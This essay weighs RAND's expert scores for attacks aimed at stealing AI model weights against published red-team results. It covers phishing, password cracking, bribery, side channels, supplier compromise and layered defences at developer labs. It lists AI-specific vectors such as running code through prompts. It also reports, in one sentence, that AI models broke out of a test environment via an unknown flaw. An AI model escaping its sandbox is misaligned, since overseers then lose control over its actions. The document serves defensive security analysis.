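Part of the gap comes from RAND's broader definition, which covers any outdated program that helps the thief. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a media program on an employee's home computer that had gone without an available update for more than two years. CISA's assessors would not normally attack anyone's home computer. Attackers in a longer campaign can also wait for the next flaw, and CISA's red team used one at the federal agency that had gone unpatched for three months. The rating of 4 for OC3 is therefore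 plausible. The 4 for OC2 was probably too high in 2024, at least for entry from outside, but AI agents have since made such flaws much easier to find.

CISA's chart for fiscal 2019, *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment RVA Mapped To The MITRE ATT&CK*, reports that phishing links in targeted emails gave initial access in 45.5 per cent of assessments. This looks like a real success rate, unlike the percentages in the later charts, because CISA made 44 assessments that year and 20 out of 44 is 45.5 per cent. Two smaller figures on the chart, 4.5 and 2.3 per cent, also match two and one out of 44.

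Attacks succeeded in 20 of 44 tests, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 61 per cent for the success rate. The middle of that range corresponds to a score of 3, one band below RAND's score for OC2. An OC2 attacker, a lone professional with six weeks, might succeed more often by trying more than malicious links, but RAND's average company also has multifactor authentication, which some of CISA's customers may have lacked in 2019.

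In CISA's five covert campaigns, phishing produced a lasting foothold at three organisations. If the true chance of success were 80 per cent, three or fewer successes out of five would happen about a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with a score of 5 for OC3, but also with much lower scores.

RAND counts default passwords under guessing and cracking, while CISA includes them in "valid accounts". CISA's 2023 chart does not show how many of its valid-account entries belong to each of RAND's vectors.

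RAND's rating of 3 for password cracking averages two very different kinds of network. RAND cites an analysis in which 6 per cent of all passwords were among the 1,000 most common. At that rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one employee at a 50-person company has such a password. The Coast Guard's 89 per cent success rate at cracking administrators' passwords is consistent with this. But CISA's red team could not crack any of 610 service-account passwords at one organisation or any of 115 at another. At 6 per cent, about 37 of the 610 would have been among the 1,000 most common, so the first organisation evidently chose these passwords with much more care.

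Prices help explain why the score for unknown flaws rises from 2 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. According to RAND, a single unknown flaw sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC2 budget covers only the cheapest. An OC3 group could buy several or find its own. The two reviewers of Georgia's voting machines found serious flaws in 12 person-weeks, far less labour than an OC3 group has, but a court had given them a machine to work on. The OC2 score looks less reliable after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026 through a previously unknown flaw.

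RAND gives OC3, OC4 and OC5 the same score, a 3, for faulty settings. This makes sense because even the best-funded state cannot exploit a fault that does not exist, so the score is mostly an estimate of how often such faults occur. Rapid7's testers exploited at least one faulty network setting in 80 per cent of their engagements, though many of these faults would not have brought a thief closer to anything valuable. Careless settings also helped CISA's teams take over the domains of the health organisation and the many-site organisation. A 3 is therefore probably too low for an ordinary company.

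Two other scores depend on how RAND would classify a case. RAND's "alternative ways to log in" include the procedures for people who have forgotten a password, and CBEST testers found help desks that hardly checked who was calling. This suggests that OC2 should score more than 1, unless RAND would count the call as social engineering, which already has a 4. CISA's team forged credentials at the many-site organisation after taking over its domain. A 2 for OC3 looks low if this counts as undermining authentication, but the case is irrelevant if the vector means breaking the encryption itself, which RAND expects only a few capable states to manage.

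### Buildings, suppliers, people and AI systems

The other 23 vectors have much less evidence.

| Attack vector | Score for OC1 / OC2 / OC3 | Best matching tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain | 1 / 2 / 4 each | None | No evidence |
| Running code by means of a prompt | 2 / 3 / 4 | None | No evidence |
| Extracting weights from a model's answers | 1 / 1 / 1 | None | No evidence |
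| Training a copy on a model's answers | 1 / 1 / 2 | None | No evidence |
| Reaching isolated networks | 1 / 1 / 2 | One covert CISA campaign | One failure, which fits |
| Side channels, such as power use or sound | 1 / 1 / 1 | None outside laboratories | No evidence |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 / 1 / 2 | None | No evidence |
| Direct physical access to systems | 1 / 1 / 3 | Veterans' medical centres | Weakly supports OC3 |
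| Planted USB sticks and similar devices | 2 / 2 / 4 | None of the whole attack | No evidence |
| Access to devices elsewhere, such as at home | 1 / 1 / 3 | None | No evidence |
| Defeating electronic locks, alarms and cameras | 1 / 1 / 1 | Washington, D.C., voting trial | One case against |
| Breaking tamper-resistant hardware; military takeover | 1 / 1 / 1 each | None | No evidence |
| Armed break-in | 1 / 1 / 1 | Mock assaults on nuclear plants | Fits, but the target was much harder |
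| Compromised services and equipment; compromised third-party code | 1 / 2 / 4 each | None with a count | No evidence |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 / 1 / 2 | One covert CISA campaign | One case in support |
| Bribery; extortion | 1 / 1 / 4 each | None | No evidence |
| Planting an employee; pressure on the organisation | 1 / 1 / 1 each | None | No evidence |
| Access that the organisation itself approves | 1 / 1 / 2 | None | No evidence |

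Thirteen of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5 for OC3, and eight of those have no test evidence. Of the eight, three are specific to AI, two concern suppliers, two are bribery and extortion, and one is planted devices. A developer who defended only against attacks demonstrated in published tests would therefore ignore most of the routes the experts consider likely to work for a crime syndicate or an insider.

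For direct physical access, the closest test was at the veterans' medical centres, where investigators reached closed rooms at 8 of 16 sites. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 25 to 75 per cent, which is consistent with the rating of 3 for OC3, although a data centre is usually harder to enter than a hospital. The result also doesn't contradict the rating of 1 for OC1 and OC2, because those ratings include the chance that a lone criminal would be too afraid of arrest to try.

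Armed break-in probably also scores a 1 because few attackers are willing to try it. The results of the 2025 exercises at nuclear plants also fit a 1, but an ordinary data centre is far less heavily guarded than a nuclear plant. In RAND's example, thieves overpowered the guard at a Chicago data facility and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Some criminals are evidently willing, so the low score is reasonable only if they rarely target AI developers.

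Electronic locks and cameras also score 1 for all three classes, which is a little surprising because RAND's appendix describes a homemade device that opened hotel rooms and activists who got into a network of security cameras. The four people who attacked the Washington voting trial watched the server room through its own webcams. These examples don't give a success rate, and watching a room is not the same as getting into it, but a small team can acquire the skills.

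Expert confidence that planted devices would work is strong, but there are no test counts to support it. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, describes a $180 USB cable that hides a remotely controlled device. Nevo guarantees that someone at a technology company would plug it in if it were left on the shelf with the other cables, but did not know whether anyone had used such a cable in a real attack. Ordinary USB sticks have caused real infections, including at American nuclear sites. Inspectors have shown that they can carry objects past guards, but no published test measures how often employees plug in what they find.

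Only one of the tests is relevant to isolated networks. CISA tried to get malicious software carried into the infrastructure operator's industrial network and had no success in several weeks. Operators of secret government networks run automatic checks for data leaking to the Internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. RAND does not make clear whether that figure is for one network or all of them, which makes a large difference. An attacker would also have to be ready when an unintended connection occurred.

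Side channels are physical traces of a computation. Nevo explains that one common encryption method multiplies and squares numbers, and these operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who measures the power use can work out the secret key. RAND cites researchers who extracted keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. An OC2 attacker could afford that, but as with Eligible Receiver's free tools, getting the equipment is not the main difficulty. The channel is too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but it could leak the key that decrypts them, which is tiny. Like the voting machine reviews, these laboratory results show that the weakness is real. They don't show whether anyone could get close enough to a real data centre to exploit it.

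A score for one attacker against one victim does not suit attacks through suppliers, which can reach many victims at once. According to Nevo, the hackers who corrupted the updates of the software company SolarWinds installed a backdoor at 18,000 organisations and then chose more than 200 of them to spy on. That is a major success for a spy service with many interests, but a thief who wants one developer's weights needs that developer to be among the supplier's customers.

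Bribery and extortion have the largest jump in the table, from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, and testers are not allowed to try either. An attacker can't keep approaching employees until one accepts, as in phishing, because people who refuse a bribe may report it. Suppose one employee in 200 would accept, and half of those who refuse go to the security staff, which ends the operation. An attacker who approaches employees at random then succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, however many employees there are. A score of 4 therefore makes sense only if attackers are good at choosing whom to approach, or if the insider approaches them. RAND's requirements for SL4 include occasional tests of employees' integrity. If developers staged bribe offers and counted how many employees reported them, the results would be the first real check on this score.

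### Steps in a chain and alternative routes

If an attack requires four independent steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A red team could therefore fail more often than not even though every step deserves a high score. In CISA's campaign against the many-site organisation, phishing and expanding access both worked, so the failure to reach the two target servers is not a reason to lower the scores for those steps.

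Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If an attacker has three independent routes that each work 20 per cent of the time, at least one works 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). With 15 such routes, the figure is 96 per cent, which matches the share of clients whose systems Positive Technologies' testers got into. The testers could have got that result even if no single vector scored above 1, so it shows that companies are easy to enter but doesn't confirm a high score for any particular method.

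These figures assume independence, which real companies violate. The table shows how far the results could move without it.

| Attack | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, all needed, 80% each | 41% | 20% | 80% |
| Three routes, one needed, 20% each | 49% | 20% | 60% |

A company that neglects its passwords probably neglects its updates too, so the same companies tend to fail at every point. This raises the success rate of the chain above 41 per cent and lowers the success rate of the alternative routes below 49 per cent. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and each of the three routes works 40 per cent of the time at careless companies and never at careful ones. Each route still works 20 per cent of the time on average, but an attacker who tries all three gets in 39 per cent of the time.

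Another reason not to multiply RAND's scores together is that each score already includes the ability to carry out the earlier steps. Multiplying the score for phishing by the score for expanding access would count the phishing twice.

### How far a run of successes should move a rating

Suppose the experts put an attack's chance of success near 50 per cent, and testers then succeed ten times out of ten. A simple way to combine the two is to treat the experts' opinion as ten earlier tests, five of them successful, which statisticians write as Beta(5,5). Adding the ten new successes gives 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, which raises the rating from 3 to 4.

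But ten published successes usually provide less evidence than ten fair tests would, because the same team may have used the same method each time, or the targets may have been unusually weak. If each test counts for only a fifth, the ten add two successes, bringing the total to 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent, and the score remains a 3.

The right discount is a matter of judgement and depends on the tests. All ten professionals who attacked the university network gained high-level access, but most found the same two flaws, so their results are closer to one test than to ten. A single success would move the estimate only to 55 per cent.

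Selective publication can justify a large discount even if the tests are otherwise perfect. If a success is ten times as likely as a failure to be published, the selection formula in the previous section also puts the estimate at about 58 per cent after ten published successes. On the same assumption, a single published failure would lower the estimate from 50 to about 41 per cent, a slightly larger change than the ten successes produce. The water utility that isolated its first infected machine within two minutes therefore deserves more weight than another account of a successful phishing email. However, the ratio of ten is invented, and CISA may be more willing than most organisations to publish a successful defence.

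### Where the experts agreed

RAND's experts differed relatively little about the four digital categories, where tests are plentiful, but widely about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, where tests are scarce. They disagreed especially about side channels and large stocks of unknown flaws. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain. Their views on extracting a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", but the table presents that vector's score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 like any other score.

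Tests could produce this pattern of agreement, since experts who have seen the same results tend to give similar estimates. It could also arise because common attacks are both easier to test and more familiar. Either way, a 4 for exposed credentials is more reliable than a 4 for bribery, but RAND publishes no ranges to show how much more. The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state attackers in OC4 and OC5.

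RAND's ratings already drew on known cases, so test results that agree with them are not fully independent confirmation, and the disagreements are more informative. The experts presumably knew how often testers report faulty settings, but still rated faulty settings only a 3. They may have had a narrower kind of mistake in mind, such as a database left open to the Internet.

### Better-protected targets

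RAND's scores all assume a victim at SL1. It publishes none for better-protected companies, although a leading developer may aim for SL3 or SL4. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and a thief must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave, while SL5 requires eight layers.

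If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 64 per cent with two layers, 41 per cent with four and 17 per cent with eight. Adding layers helps this much only if they are independent. Those at the federal agency were not, because control of the domain defeated every barrier at once.

The limit on outgoing data could matter even more. At one gigabyte a day, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model would take almost three years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

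Phishing and stolen passwords may give a thief a foothold even at an SL3 company, so high scores for those first steps may still be right. Those scores are much weaker evidence of how feasible the whole theft is. The closest tests of that are probably CISA's attempts on the many-site organisation's two servers and on the operator's industrial devices. Both failed within about three months, which suggests that a small team would struggle against a good inner barrier. However, neither target had to serve customers over the Internet, as a commercial model does.

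Stronger digital defences also make the untested routes more important. Suppose phishing works for a thief 80 per cent of the time, bribery works either 5 or 30 per cent of the time, and the two are independent.

| | Bribery works 5% of the time | Bribery works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company, phishing works 80% of the time | 81% | 86% |
| Hardened company, phishing works 10% of the time | 15% | 37% |

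Using the higher figure for bribery more than doubles the estimated risk at the hardened company but hardly changes it at the ordinary one. The public record is therefore least helpful to the developers with the best defences, because the attacks that could still succeed against them are mostly ones that nobody tests.

Expert opinion doesn't help much there either. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

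### Ratings for algorithmic insights

The follow-up report on algorithmic insights could in principle show whether a second panel agreed with the first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors in the same nine categories, and say they inherited 38 and added six. The new ones include former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and asking questions that draw out a secret in conversation.

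The two lists overlap less than this suggests. Only 30 of the 44 vectors in the newer list have a clear counterpart by name in the 2024 table. Eight vectors from the 2024 table, including password cracking and large stocks of unknown flaws, no longer have separate entries. Eight vectors in the newer list, such as seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, are missing from the 2024 table but not marked as new. A vector-by-vector comparison would therefore be incomplete even with full scores.

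The report does not include the full scores. It refers readers to an appendix for them, but that appendix is about dividing information into compartments. It also describes the method in two ways, as yes-or-no judgements converted to a five-point scale and as ratings from 1 to 5. The report gives only general findings, some of which differ from the earlier scores.

The second panel rated exposed credentials, faulty settings, social engineering and attacks through third-party software as feasible even for amateurs. In the 2024 table, exposed credentials and social engineering score 3 for OC1 and faulty settings score 2, so those ratings are broadly compatible, but third-party code scores only 1. This mismatch may exist because the panels answered different questions, since an attack can be feasible and still usually fail. Corrupting a popular free program may also have become easier between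 2024 and 2025. No published test can distinguish between these explanations.

The panels also rated human intelligence threats differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants considered these threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, while the 2024 panel gave all five vectors in the category a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2. The ratings differ partly because the thief wants different things in each case. Weights fill a large file on a guarded server, but a researcher can accidentally give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in attacks on suppliers, which may also have influenced the group's concerns.

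The existing tests are better evidence about the theft of insights than about the theft of weights. Insights are in documents, messages and code that many employees can open, so a thief who controls the company's Windows domain may be able to read them without going further. CISA's red team regularly gained that level of control, and at one organisation it could read the security staff's email. The inner barriers that stopped the team elsewhere would not protect an idea that someone had described in an ordinary message.
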